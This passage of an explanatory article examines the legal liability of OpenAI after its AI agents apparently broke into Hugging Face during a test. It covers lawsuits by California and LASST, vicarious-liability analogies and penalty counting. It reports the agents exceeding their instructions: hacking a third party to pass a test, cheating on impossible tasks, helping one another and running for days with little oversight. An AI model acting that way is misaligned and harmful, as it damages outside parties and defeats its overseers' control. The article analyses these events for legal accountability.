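Lack of intent helps a defendant much less in a civil case. California has sued OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and under its public nuisance law. It doesn't have to show that anyone at the company wanted to hack Hugging Face. Part of its case is about what people did rather than what the agents chose, because the state says OpenAI misled the public by promising strict controls on its tests.

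### As if OpenAI had done it itself

LASST, a nonprofit that brings public-interest lawsuits, sued OpenAI in California in September. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, quotes LASST's claim that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". OpenAI says the suit has no merit. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that LASST also accuses OpenAI of knowing that the agents were out of control, which would make OpenAI responsible for its own conduct too.

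In its simplest version, LASST's claim is that whoever puts an AI agent to work should answer for what it does as if they had done it themselves. The law already treats employers somewhat like this. In an English case of 1862, a bus driver pulled across the road to block a rival company's bus and overturned it. His employers had expressly forbidden drivers to obstruct other buses, but they still had to pay because he had done it in the course of his work. OpenAI's agents also broke their instructions while trying to do the job OpenAI had given them, which was to pass a test.

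One good reason for a rule of this general kind is that people shouldn't be able to lower the standard of care they owe to others by using an AI program in place of a human, as the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin (2024) argued. If OpenAI had hired 700 contractors who broke into Hugging Face to pass their probation, it would have had a hard time persuading anyone that it wasn't responsible. Under a California statute in force since January 2026, a developer or user of AI can't defend itself by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously, although it can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable.

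Treating the attack as if it were OpenAI's own act is a sensible way to decide who pays compensation. Hugging Face would recover its losses from the company that ran the test for its own benefit, as it would under strict liability. But using the same rule to decide guilt would be unfair, because it would treat the agents' intention as OpenAI's and imply that the company hacked Hugging Face deliberately, which is false on the available evidence.

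The rule would also be harder to apply elsewhere. OpenAI both built and ran these agents, so there was only one company to pursue. If a hospital rented an agent from a developer and the agent broke into a pharmacy's records, the rule would make the hospital pay for a fault that might lie in the agent's training. The hospital would need a way to recover the money from the developer.

The dispute over how to count actions could also matter here, because a judge who sets a penalty has to decide how many there were. International Business Times UK reports that California wants each defendant to pay $2,500 for every violation it proves. If a court treated the whole attack as one violation, the penalty would be $2,500. If it counted each of the 700 agents separately, the penalty would be $1.75 million.

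### The agents' conduct as evidence

Courts could also use the agents' visible conduct as evidence for dividing fault among people, without deciding whether the agents really had intentions. Accident investigators use flight recorders in much the same way, to find out what the pilots, the mechanics and the manufacturer did wrong.

The transcripts show that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks, so an investigator could ask whether the people who wrote the test gave enough warning about such tasks and whether OpenAI should have removed them. The agents' training is also relevant because they readily helped one another. Some agents had days to run, and an investigator could ask who allowed this and who was supposed to be watching. None of these questions depends on whether an agent's written reasoning reveals its real motive. But a court can't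 determine from the agents' conduct alone what OpenAI's staff knew in June.

That requires somebody to obtain OpenAI's records, and accounts of the company's openness differ. Wijk and colleagues called it "very forthcoming". The California Attorney General says OpenAI obstructed the state's inquiry and answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. Both may be describing their own experience accurately. The researchers had agreed on seven questions about a period of less than three weeks and let OpenAI redact what they published. The state wants details of every incident the company knows about and may use those details against it.

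Kanchwala's *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test* reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI to see whether it had broken consumer protection law. Members of a US Senate subcommittee also wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*. California filed its suit on 16 November, and reports up to early December mention no ruling on its claims.

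Hugging Face would have been the obvious plaintiff in a negligence suit, but it preferred not to go to court, according to ABC Color's *California demanda a OpenAI por falta de seguridad de sus modelos* (2026). The courts may therefore decide whether OpenAI misled the public or created a nuisance without deciding whether it owed Hugging Face anything for the break-in.
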